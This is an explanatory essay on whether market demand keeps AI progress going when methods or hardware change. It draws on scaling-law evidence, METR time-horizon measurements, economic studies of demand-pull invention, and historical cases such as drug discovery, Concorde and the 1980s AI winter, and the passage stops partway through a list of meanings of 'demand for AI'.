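# Market demand and the continuation of AI progress across changes of method and hardware

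## What the claim says and what it needs to be true

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since about 2010, mostly through one family of methods. Developers build neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units, and train them on very large amounts of data using specialised chips. Nobody knows how long these methods will keep improving. Some forecasters think it hardly matters. They argue that better AI would earn so much money that, if today's methods stop improving, companies will pay for research until somebody finds new ones. The persistence claim is that economic demand keeps AI progressing whatever method or hardware is dominant.

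The claim is usually made in reply to the objection that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at more or less any mental task, needs a "new paradigm" and is therefore far off. Today's best-known systems are large language models (LLMs), networks that learn mainly by predicting text, and many critics think they will never amount to AGI. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection. It lists six problems, including reliability and continual learning (picking up new skills after training ends), argues that LLMs have made no progress on any of them, and concludes that the time until AGI is the time it will take to solve them all.

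In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AI progress would not stall for long if LLMs stopped improving. He expects "a few months of confusion" while the leading companies try proposals they already have, after which progress would resume. Even if a breakthrough as large as the LLM itself were needed, he estimates from the dates of earlier discoveries that it might be only a few years away.

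Alexander hardly mentions money. His reasons are that the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and that the computing needed to try a new idea at full size already exists. But money pays for both, and the economic form of the argument makes that explicit. Economists use "demand pull" to mean the influence of expected sales on how much people invent and of what kind, and "technology push" to mean the influence of what science and engineering make possible. The persistence claim depends on demand pull being strong enough to keep progress going. Critics point to technology push and reply that money cannot buy an idea that nobody has had yet.

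### Four things that can be replaced

People use "new paradigm" for changes of very different size, and it helps to separate four levels.

- A paradigm is a shared way of building AI that sets what researchers try to improve. Programmers once wrote the rules of an AI system by hand, and progress meant better rules. Under deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on examples, progress means better networks, more data and more computing.
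- An architecture is the design of a neural network. The LSTM (long short-term memory) reads a sentence one word after another and carries a running memory along. The transformer, which dates from 2017, uses an "attention" mechanism to pick out the most relevant parts of the input, and it displaced the LSTM in most language work.
- A training method is the procedure that adjusts the network. Developers who once relied almost entirely on text prediction now add long rounds of trial and error on the same architecture.
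- The hardware substrate is the physical kind of machine that does the computing. Most developers use graphics processors (GPUs); Google designed its own chip for the purpose, the tensor processing unit. Optical devices, which compute with light, would be a bigger departure.

A change at one level can leave the others alone. Yann LeCun won the Turing Award in 2018 and ran AI research at Meta before leaving to found AMI Labs. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports his argument, made in Seoul in October 2026, that the next breakthrough will come from "world models", systems that predict how the physical world changes in response to an action. His design for them, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, would replace the LLM and the way developers train it but keep deep learning. This is a narrower change than journalists often suggest when they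 present him as thinking the whole field took a wrong turn. Alexander sees Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic, as departing further from current methods, since Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else.

The persistence claim depends a good deal on how far the successor departs from current methods. A successor that is still a deep network could probably use the chips, the data centres and most of the engineers that companies already have, while one that is not might use few of them. Past "paradigm shifts" are hard to count because they also differ in how much they changed. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the transformer (an architecture) in 2017, learning from human feedback (a training method) in 2022, and models that reason step by step before answering (partly a training method, partly a way of running the model) in 2024. Treating these as equal steps gives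 a short average wait for the next one.

### What goes into a model

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, estimates that the largest training runs probably use more than 10^26 operations, and that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. Inference compute is the number of operations used each time someone runs the trained model. It used to matter little for capability, but since reasoning models arrived, developers can get better answers from the same model by letting it run for longer.

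The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it according to how well it did. RL works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming. This limitation often comes up in arguments about how general recent progress is.

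A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error or performance to compute, data or size. A common form is

error = E + a / C^b

where C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b come from fitting the curve to past models. The exponent b is small, and everything depends on it. If b were 0.1, ten times the compute would remove about a fifth of the removable error, and halving it would take 2^10, or roughly 1,000, times the compute. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, once worked through a case in which raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of working computer programs from about 65% to about 75%. A billion dollars would apparently have bought about 80%, and a trillion only 90%. Yet the record at the time was already above those figures, because people had found cleverer ways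 to use existing models. A scaling law holds the method fixed, and in practice the method moves.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a given level of performance needs, with hardware held fixed. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that it improves two- to sixfold a year. Efficiency and compute multiply, so combining that improvement with fivefold annual growth in compute is equivalent to using 10 to 30 times more compute each year. If developers stopped enlarging their training runs, efficiency would keep improving, at least for a while. Those gains might not last, because researchers find them by running experiments, which also need compute.

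### Measuring progress, and stalls that depend on the measure

A stall here means a lasting fall in the rate of progress to a small fraction of its earlier trend. A milder slowdown or a pause of a few months doesn't count. Four measures of this rate are in common use.

The best-known measure is the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which it predicts an AI agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt them, fits a curve of success against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later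 estimates put the doubling time at around four months.

The time horizon is a less uniform unit than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. Some of the models' speed through the shorter range therefore came from how horizons are measured. METR (2026) also cautioned that its error bars have reached about a factor of two in each direction, and that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

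The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, using a statistical model that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability. The index remains useful after AI models reach the top score on any single benchmark, but it misses whatever the benchmarks all fail to measure.

Another measure is the price of a fixed capability, which is what a buyer pays to reach a stated level of performance. The last measure is revenue. For young companies, this usually means the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rather than an audited annual figure.

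Price, revenue and capability can move separately, sometimes for years. Price can fall while the best models stop improving, because developers can train a small model to imitate a large one ("distillation"). This makes an existing ability cheaper but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot by itself advance the frontier. Revenue can keep rising after capability has stopped improving, as slower industries start buying. Measured capability can also rise while costs increase. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series on AI scaling, remarked in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026 that heavier spending on inference could push METR's horizons up while the cost of each answer rises sharply, because a benchmark that ignores cost would not show the increase.

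In late 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and some critics announced that deep learning had hit a wall. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, a commentary from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), pointed out that gains from later training and from longer reasoning at run time were continuing. On this account, someone who watched only pretraining would have wrongly concluded that AI progress had stopped.

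Two current measures also disagree. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updates its capability measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real research tasks the company's AI completes at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Naam's evidence comes from two companies, OpenAI and Google, over a short period. Still, it is much easier to defend the claim that progress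 will continue on checkable tasks than the claim that it will continue on research work in general.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that AI will keep progressing can mean at least three things.

The weakest version of the claim is eventual recovery, meaning that if today's methods stop yielding progress, AI will at some point start improving again. Quick resumption is the stronger claim that progress returns to roughly its old rate after a gap of months, or perhaps a year or two. The strongest is independence, the claim that the rate does not depend on the paradigm at all, so a forecaster can extend the trend line without considering what produces it. Alexander argues for quick resumption, but his advice comes close to independence, since he recommends extrapolating from current LLM scaling even if LLMs fall short of AGI.

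Suppose an index climbs ten points a year until the method behind it stops producing gains. The index stays flat for a decade, then a new method arrives and it climbs ten points a year again. Twenty years after the stall began, the index is 100 points higher, whereas the old trend would have put it 200 points higher. In this case eventual recovery was true, but quick resumption and independence were both false. Anyone looking back from year twenty might well still count the case as a success for the persistence claim, because the technology outlived its dominant method.

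AI's own history is somewhat similar. Alexander's list of landmarks goes from the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network) in 1967 straight to modern deep learning in 2010. Neural networks did come back, but a return after 43 years gives very little support to a forecast that progress will continue over the next five.

More recent cases are better evidence, but they support less than people sometimes conclude from them. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply to Ord, notes that researchers have already found a new way to scale twice and may well do so again. That supports eventual recovery and, because the gaps were short, lends some support to quick resumption. It doesn't establish independence, the claim that the rate of progress doesn't depend on the paradigm. The turn to reasoning models in 2024 kept the transformer, pretraining and the same kinds of chips, and steady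 progress through one small change could also be luck. Showing independence would require several replacements under comparable demand, some of them at the deeper levels, with about the same rate of progress each time.

Evidence from the current paradigm counts against independence. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in building AI. The Infobae article says the figure is based on an index that Anthropic itself uses, which thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* calls the ECI. The estimate deserves caution because Anthropic redacted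 most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and because the index covers tasks that are easy to check. But if METR is even roughly right, the rate of progress depends on how much the present models help people build the next ones. That help is a property of the method, and demand alone doesn't determine it. A successor method whose models were worse at programming might therefore progress more slowly even if demand were the same.

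### Five premises

The economic argument for persistence runs through five steps:

1. Buyers want better AI. It is not enough that they want AI; they have to pay more for improvement than they would for last year's model at a lower price.
2. Developers can fund it. They have to keep enough of the benefit as income (economists call this value capture), or persuade investors that they will, to cover research and capital spending, the money that goes into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips.
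3. Funding buys progress. Another billion dollars of research and computing has to yield a noticeable improvement.
4. Computing supply can expand. Chip factories, power stations and builders have to keep up with the orders.
5. When the old way tires, somebody finds a successor and the industry adopts it. Adoption can fail even after discovery, through lock-in: a method or machine persists because switching is costly, even where another might be better.

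The best-known doubters question different premises. Ord doubts the third because he thinks the gains are steady but come from exponentially increasing inputs, and he expects appreciable slowing from 2027. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun doubts the present method can reach real intelligence. If he is right, the argument depends entirely on the fifth premise. Bengio and colleagues question the second, warning that companies may sharply cut their spending on scaling if the investments fail to bring in revenue.

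LeCun also worries about finance. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports his prediction of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raise their prices. Yet his own company, AMI Labs, raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round to build an alternative to LLMs. So investors are already funding the most prominent critic of LLMs to work on a possible successor while LLMs still work, though he may not find one. Alexander thinks the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms as long as LLMs keep improving. This is in tension with the few months of confusion he expects, because proposals that nobody has tried at scale may take longer than that to sort through.

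If each of the five premises had a 90% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 59%. But the failure or success of one premise affects the others. Disappointing returns would frighten investors, who would then cancel orders for chips, while a method that needed less computing would ease constraints on both supply and finance. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) supplied the International AI Safety Report with a scenario in which progress stalls by 2030. In the OECD's view, the stall could result from any one of diminishing returns (a failure of premise three), limits on computing and other inputs (premise four), a large drop in investment (premise two) or the absence of major algorithmic breakthroughs (premise five).

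Eventual recovery depends much less on the five premises. A university group could still find the successor method in 2040 even if half the industry had gone bankrupt. Quick resumption needs all five premises to hold at about the same time, in the months just after the old method has disappointed the people paying for it.

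## Whether demand brings forth invention: theory and historical cases

Economists have argued for decades about whether inventions come because people will pay for them or because science makes them possible. Jacob Schmookler, an economist at the University of Minnesota, made the best-known case for demand. His opponents thought that technology grows out of existing knowledge more or less by itself. Schmookler agreed that every invention builds on earlier ideas, but he said this didn't explain why people can take so long to use new knowledge, or why they make only some of the inventions that their knowledge allows. He thought expected costs and profits explained most of both. The money now going into AI is good evidence that somebody will find the next method if Schmookler was right, but much weaker evidence if his opponents were.

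### Patents and investment

In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), Schmookler counted American patents by the industry that would use them and compared the counts with each industry's investment. His data were best for railways, and he had already published some of that work in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962). That paper compared railway share prices, his measure of expected profit, with railway investment and the number of railway patents over roughly a century.

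Share prices, investment and patents rose and fell together. Share prices peaked in 1889, investment in 1891 and patents in 1892. In the next cycle share prices peaked in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912, and these were the highest levels in the record. Patents usually turned one to three years after investment. Schmookler gave this lag little weight because the Patent Office took a year or so to grant a patent, and he concluded that inventing and investing happened at about the same time. Still, the order of events made him doubt that waves of invention had caused the waves of investment.

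Most patents cover small improvements, so perhaps a few big inventions had started each boom. Schmookler checked this with a chronology of about 250 important railway inventions. When dates were doubtful, he chose those that put the inventions first, but the inventions still led investment at six turning points, lagged at six and tied at two.

Schmookler reasoned that an improvement to a locomotive costs about as much to invent whether the manufacturer sells 100 locomotives a year or 1,000, but earns about ten times as much with 1,000. Inventors therefore push harder to finish their work when sales are high. Companies that set their research budgets as a fixed share of sales also spend more on research at those times. He admitted that he couldn't tell whether investment itself encouraged invention or whether the same business conditions encouraged both.

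He also admitted that the inventions that found an industry have to come first. For American railways, people abroad had made almost all of them. So his evidence is about how demand improves an established technology, and is weak evidence about where a new one comes from. For AI, it bears more on improvements to the transformer than on whatever might replace deep learning. Schmookler attributed the railways' long decline to investors and inventors moving to cars, lorries and buses. This roughly fits the persistence claim, since transport went on improving after one form of it had passed its peak. But the railway figures don't show that demand for transport produced the car.

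The comparison across industries looked even more favourable to demand. Scherer (1982) reports in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* that Schmookler found differences in investment accounted statistically for 85% to 92% of the differences between industries in patents on the equipment they used. Industries that invested twice as much had about twice as many of these patents. When Schmookler instead sorted patents by the industry that had produced them and compared them with that industry's sales, the figure fell to about 43%. He attributed the drop to differences in knowledge between fields. Chemical and electronics companies produced many more inventions per dollar of sales than companies with less science to draw on, but they aimed those inventions at whichever industries were buying.

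Scherer pointed out that the investment comparison covered at most 23 industries, with too many old ones such as clothing, lumber and paper. He repeated it using patents from 443 large corporations and 245 manufacturing industries. He still found a link between demand and invention, but it looked less like a general law. Investment now accounted for 54% of the variation in equipment patents, and in one version of the analysis, doubling an industry's investment went along with only about 60% more patents. For inventions of materials, demand accounted for only 15% to 20% of the variation.

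### Why a need is not the same as demand

By the 1970s several studies had asked companies where their successful innovations came from, and most of the answers pointed to the market. In Myers and Marquis's study, the main stimulus was market factors in 45% of cases, manufacturing needs in 30% and technical opportunity in only 21%. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed eight of the most widely cited studies of this kind and thought the whole literature was flawed.

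Mowery and Rosenberg's main complaint, as summarised in Chidamber and Kon's *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (1993), was that the studies confused demand with human wants. People have unlimited wants, and any product that sells must satisfy one of them, so a researcher who looks for a want behind a successful product will always find one. Demand is the narrower concept of how much buyers will purchase at a given price. To show that demand had caused an innovation, Mowery and Rosenberg wanted evidence that the demand curve had shifted, meaning that buyers were willing to purchase more than before at the same price.

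People had wanted a cure for bacterial infections for thousands of years before Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin by accident in 1928, so long-standing demand can't explain why the discovery came that year. Demand does help explain what happened later, when the Second World War brought large orders and American companies learned to make penicillin in bulk.

Supporters of the persistence claim often make the kind of argument Mowery and Rosenberg objected to. AGI would surely be worth trillions of dollars, but so would a treatment that stopped ageing, and nobody concludes from this that such a treatment is five years away. The demand that could fund a new AI method consists of what customers spend on current models and what investors will advance against future sales. Both can rise or fall while the desire for AGI stays the same.

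Mowery and Rosenberg also objected that several of the studies looked only at successes, and that some measured how innovations spread rather than how they were invented. They added that the studies tended to leave out basic research because it happened so long before the product. Chidamber and Kon describe a study that did include it. In 1976 Casey traced high-fructose corn syrup, a cheap substitute for sugar, through scientific and industrial records from 1932 to 1972. He found that the innovation came from medical research on how cells process food rather than from research aimed at a product. Industrial buyers had good reason to want a cheaper sweetener, but they wouldn't have known to pay for that research.

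Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that innovation needs demand but denied that demand is sufficient. If they were right, interviews with successful companies can't show how much demand matters. To find out, we would need a case in which demand changed for reasons unrelated to the technology.

### Ageing populations and new drugs

A large market can attract research, but this effect is hard to isolate because a good product can also create a large market. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) separated the two effects by using the ageing of the American population. The large generation born after the Second World War was young in the 1970s and middle-aged by the 1990s. As it aged, the potential market shrank for drugs that young people take and grew for drugs that middle-aged people take. These changes had almost nothing to do with whether chemists had good ideas for either kind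 of drug.

They divided prescription drugs into 33 categories and used household surveys from the late 1990s to estimate how much people of each age spent on each category. They held this age pattern fixed and let only population and income change between 1970 and 2000, which gave them a measure of potential market size that a popular new drug could hardly affect. They then compared this measure with the number of drugs the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), approved in each category.

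When a drug category's potential market grew by 1% more than others, the category gained about 4% more new non-generic drugs. The increase was about 4% to 6% for more radical innovations, meaning drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States. People also used more of the drugs in growing categories, so the actual market grew by about 4% for every 1% of potential growth. These large responses are therefore consistent with new drugs increasing roughly in proportion to actual sales.

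The more radical drugs seemed to respond most to the size of the market five years later. Since a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, companies were apparently choosing projects based on demand 10 to 20 years ahead. This supports the persistence claim, because it means that a forecast companies believe can justify starting research even without current customers. But demographic forecasts are unusually reliable, and nobody has a comparable forecast of AI revenue in 2040.

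Acemoglu and Linn note that their estimate compares drug categories with each other and removes whatever affected all of them at once, so it shows how companies divide research between diseases. Without that adjustment, a 1% larger market went along with only 0.22% more non-generic drugs and 0.41% more drugs with new ingredients. Other things were changing as well, so these aren't clean estimates of the effect of total demand. Still, the persistence claim is about total progress, so the much larger figure can't be used to support it. AI companies might readily move researchers from chatbots to robots when profits shift, but that wouldn't show how much progress the whole field will make.

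The larger figure also depends on how the analysis was done. Acemoglu and Linn gave more weight to categories in which people spend more. Without the weights, the estimated response for non-generic drugs fell by half and was no longer statistically significant, although the response for new ingredients held up. When they left out antibiotics, neither result was significant. They also counted drugs without measuring their quality, and noted that the extra drugs a bigger market attracts may be less useful than the rest. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues estimated a much smaller response of about 0.25% more new chemical entities for a 1% larger market.

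Demand may have even less effect on the science that precedes new drugs. Medicare Part D began to pay for older Americans' prescriptions in 2006, which suddenly increased the market for some kinds of drug. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, found that this had no causal effect on biomedical research over the next ten years. In wind power, Nemet (2009), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, found that the number of highly cited patents, a proxy for important inventions, fell sharply just as government policy was creating a market worth billions of dollars. A booming market can make it more profitable to build more of the existing design than to look for a better one. The same could happen in AI, where the returns to building another data centre for LLMs are easier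 to estimate than the returns to developing a replacement for LLMs.

### Testing push and pull together

Most of these studies measure demand and control for science. Hötte (2023), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, tested both influences at once, using 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012. She linked the industries by the goods they sold to each other and by the patents they cited from each other. If demand pull is strong, an industry should produce more patents when its own market grows, or when the industries that use its inventions use them more. If technology push is strong, an industry should invent and sell more when the industries whose knowledge it draws on produce new patents.

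The results supported technology push. Industries grew faster and invented more when the fields they drew on were inventing more, and the effect was strongest after 2000. Demand pull did not explain growth or innovation. Industries whose patents were used more by others went on to innovate slightly less, perhaps because their technology was already mature.

This result is the hardest to reconcile with the persistence claim, but it doesn't cancel the evidence from drugs. Hötte had no change in demand that was clearly independent of the technology, as ageing was for drugs. She also looked for the effect of growth in an industry's market. If companies respond to sales they expect in ten years' time, as drug companies seem to, they may do much of their inventing before the market grows, and her test could miss it. Patents also record some kinds of progress poorly, and the study covers only manufacturing,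 not software. The study does give a reason to distrust the simple correlation between busy industries and inventive ones, since new technology can produce both.

It helps to write down how the two influences combine. In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Linn's model, companies keep adding research until it no longer pays, and the result is

innovations per year = d × profit − r

where profit is what the company with the best product earns in a year, d is the number of innovations that a dollar of research yields, and r is the interest rate. If the right-hand side is negative, nobody does the research.

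Suppose that leading a market is worth $100 million a year, that a billion dollars of research yields one innovation on average, and that the interest rate is 5%. The model gives 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 innovations a year, or one every 20 years. Doubling the market triples the rate, to about one every seven years. But if research becomes half as productive, the original market supports no research, and doubling the market only brings the rate back to one every 20 years. The numbers are invented and the model is crude, but it shows why progress can be slow even when demand is strong.

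The demand-pull theory survives in a weaker form, in which demand steers inventive effort and, probably less strongly, raises the total amount of it. What the effort yields depends on what is feasible with the knowledge and tools of the time. Nintil's *Handbook of the Economics of Innovation*, a summary of the field, borrows Nathan Rosenberg's phrase and calls economic need a "focusing device". People look harder where there is a need, but sometimes there is nothing to find yet. For a successor to LLMs, the uncertain quantity is d, which can't be learned from evidence about demand.

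### Drug discovery

The pharmaceutical industry supplied the best evidence that companies follow demand, and in the same decades it had one of the longest declines in research productivity on record.

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of about 80-fold. They called this "Eroom's law", spelling Moore's name backwards, because Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers have needed ever more researchers to sustain that pace, so falling research productivity doesn't always stop progress. Demand for medicines was strong throughout the period, and drug companies responded by rapidly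 increasing their spending, while the number of new drugs a year stayed fairly steady for much of the period.

Research tools improved enormously over the same period. Scannell and colleagues noted that DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. They suggested several reasons why drug discovery had become harder anyway. New drugs have to compete with effective older ones that are now cheap generics, and regulators became more cautious after each scandal. Companies also tended to add staff and money without much evidence that it would help, and they put too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules against isolated targets. AI developers face similar competition from older products, because a new model has to be better than last year's model, which now sells at a much lower price.

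The decline has since stopped. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Ringel, Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs per dollar had started to rise after about 2010. The FDA's main drug centre approved 21 new drugs in 2010, 59 in 2018 and 50 in 2024. Ringel and colleagues attributed most of the rise to better information about which biological targets matter in people, much of it from human genetics. Part of the recovery also came from companies moving towards rare diseases, where they can charge high prices and run smaller trials. Drugs for rare diseases made up about half of the approvals in 2024.

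Both sides can use this case. Demand kept the industry alive through 60 years of falling productivity until the science improved, which fits the view that progress eventually recovers. But a quick recovery would have been a bad forecast at almost any point between 1950 and 2010, even though sick people remained willing to pay for treatment. An AI industry with the same pattern might keep releasing models every year while the cost of the same amount of improvement doubled every few years.

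### Supersonic passenger flight

Concorde failed for a different reason. Engineers had solved the technical problem, and passengers and airlines wouldn't pay what the solution cost.

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962. It first flew in 1969, entered service in January 1976, and crossed the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound in about three and a half hours, half the time of an ordinary jet. In the 1960s airlines took out options on about 70 of the aircraft. The large American carriers Pan Am and TWA dropped theirs in January 1973, months before the oil crisis made Concorde's heavy fuel use even more expensive. The United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land that year because of the noise, which ruled out many possible routes. Congress had already stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. Only 14 Concordes went into airline service, all with British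 Airways and Air France, the national carriers of the countries that had paid more than £1 billion to develop it.

Concorde carried about 100 passengers. The Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970, could carry about four times as many at much lower cost per seat, and airlines bought it in large numbers. Passengers no doubt wanted shorter flights, but most cared more about price. Concorde made its last commercial flight in October 2003, three years after a crash near Paris killed 113 people. Boom, an American company, flew a small supersonic test aircraft in January 2025, but no airline has sold a supersonic ticket since Concorde retired.

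The number of airline passengers in the world rose from about 300 million in 1970 to more than 4 billion in 2019, but the cruising speed of new airliners hardly changed. Manufacturers worked on fuel use, range and reliability because airlines paid for those. Someone in 1970 who correctly expected the market to grow, and concluded that aircraft speeds would keep rising as they had since 1920, would have been badly wrong about speed.

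AI could follow the same course if most customers want today's abilities at a lower price. Research spending would then go into making models cheaper and more reliable, and the most capable models would improve slowly. A faster aircraft doesn't help its manufacturer design the next one, but AI companies use their own best models in research, so they have a reason to want better ones even if their customers are satisfied. Whether building better models is worth the cost again depends on how much the research yields.

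### Expert systems, Lisp machines and the AI winter

AI has already been through a cycle of strong sales and collapse, with expert systems. These programs apply large sets of hand-written rules, mostly of the form "if this is true, then do that", which engineers obtain by interviewing human experts. The best-known commercial example was XCON, which the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) started using in 1980 to work out which parts a customer's order needed. According to Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, XCON was saving DEC about $40 million a year by 1986, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

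Many companies built and ran such programs on Lisp machines, computers designed for Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. Ordinary computers ran Lisp slowly, so Lisp machines had special circuits for the operations that Lisp programs perform constantly, such as checking the type of a piece of data. They also came with excellent programming tools. Companies such as Symbolics sold the machines, often for $70,000 or more.

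Buyers lost interest in expert systems because the programs were expensive to maintain. Whenever DEC's products changed, the rules in its system, XCON, had to change too. By 1987 XCON had more than 6,000 rules, and its engineers reported rewriting about half of them each year. A new rule could also interfere with old ones in ways that were hard to predict. The programs didn't learn from experience, and they could fail absurdly on a case slightly outside their intended area. Many companies found that a system that did well in a demonstration wasn't worth maintaining, or that they could get most of the benefit from an ordinary program.

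Lisp machines also faced competition from general-purpose workstations. Companies such as Sun sold far more of these, so they could afford to improve the processors faster. By about 1987 workstations ran Lisp roughly as well for much less money, using good compilers from software companies. Other suppliers rewrote their expert-system tools in C, which ran well on almost any computer. The market for Lisp machines, worth perhaps half a billion dollars a year, largely disappeared, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Even if expert systems had kept selling well, customers would probably have run them on other machines.

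People in the field call the period that followed an "AI winter", a sharp fall in funding and commercial interest after high expectations. There had been an earlier one in the 1970s, when governments cut their support, notably in Britain after a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. In 1984 Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, two researchers who remembered those cuts, warned colleagues that another winter was coming. The American military's research agency reduced its AI spending in the late 1980s, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government programme to build computers for logical reasoning, ended in 1992 without the commercial success its planners had hoped for.

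Research continued through all of this, much of it on approaches that had little to do with expert systems. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published an influential paper on backpropagation, the method developers still use to adjust a neural network's connections during training. By 1989 LeCun and colleagues had a network reading handwritten postcodes. Judea Pearl gave reasoning under uncertainty a firmer mathematical basis in 1988, while researchers at IBM developed statistical methods for speech recognition and translation. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

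So AI research continued, and sales and optimism fell much further than the rate at which researchers produced useful ideas. This partly supports the persistence claim, since small groups on ordinary academic or corporate budgets developed the methods that eventually mattered. But it also suggests that commercial demand had little to do with developing them. Companies had spent their AI money on rule-based systems and Lisp machines, and when those disappointed them, they mostly stopped spending on AI instead of paying for a search for something better.

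After the collapse of 1987, it took about 25 years for a different method to attract investment on a larger scale, following the success of deep networks at recognising images in 2012. Much of that delay arose because the method was not yet feasible. Backpropagation was already available in 1986, but the computers of the time could train only small networks, and the internet did not yet provide large amounts of text and labelled pictures to train them on.

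Alexander would presumably answer that the researchers and computers are already in place this time, and he would have a point, since a successor method that can run on today's machines wouldn't have to wait for hardware as neural networks did. But customers and investors could still leave before the successor is ready, and today's industry has more to lose if they do because it is much larger than that of the 1980s.

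### Choosing the cases fairly

People who argue that AI will probably keep improving usually cite other technologies that did so for decades, often through several changes of method, such as chips, solar panels, batteries and DNA sequencing. But they choose these examples from technologies that are important now, and a technology that stopped improving in 1975 is less likely to be one of them.

The bias can be large. If 100 technologies are all improving quickly, and one in five of those still improving stalls for good in each decade, about 33 are left after 50 years. A historian who studies only those 33 will find no stalls and may conclude that progress of this kind is very dependable, even though each technology had a 20% chance of stalling every ten years. Knowing that all 33 had strong demand doesn't make that conclusion safer, because many of the other 67 may have had it too.

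Mowery and Rosenberg make a version of the same point when they criticize studies of successful innovations. Chidamber and Kon add that even studies that include failures can go wrong, because managers who are short of money tend to cancel the projects with the least certain market first. The more radical projects may therefore never get far enough to be counted as failures.

These three cases show that strong demand can coexist with decades of falling productivity, the end of progress in one direction, and a collapse. They can't show how often such things happen, because three cases of trouble are no fairer a sample than a list of successes.

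To test whether demand makes stalls in progress rarer or shorter, a researcher would need to pick a past date, say 1960 or 1985, and include every technology that met some rule at the time, such as ten years of rapid improvement and a certain level of sales. The rule couldn't use anything that happened later. The researcher would record how strong demand was at the start and then follow every case forward, noting when improvement slowed, how long the slowdown lasted, and whether a new method ended it. The sample would also have to include technologies with weak demand, for comparison.

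Historians would also have to choose the measure of progress in advance. If they can choose it afterwards, or switch from railways to transport when railway invention declines, they can find persistent progress almost anywhere. Railway invention went into a long decline after 1912 while transport as a whole kept improving, and airliners stopped getting faster while flying got cheaper.

Even a sample chosen this way would miss important technologies. One drawn in 1985 that required healthy sales would have included expert systems and Lisp machines but left out neural networks, which hardly anyone was buying.

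## What buyers pay for, and whether they pay for better models

Mowery and Rosenberg complained that earlier studies mixed up what people want with what they will buy. Discussions of AI often mix up more than that, because people use "demand for AI" to mean at least four things:

- use, or how many people and companies run AI models and how heavily;
- spending, or what they pay in total;
- willingness to pay extra for a better model, compared with one that is cheaper or a year old;
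- investors' expectations of what customers will spend later.

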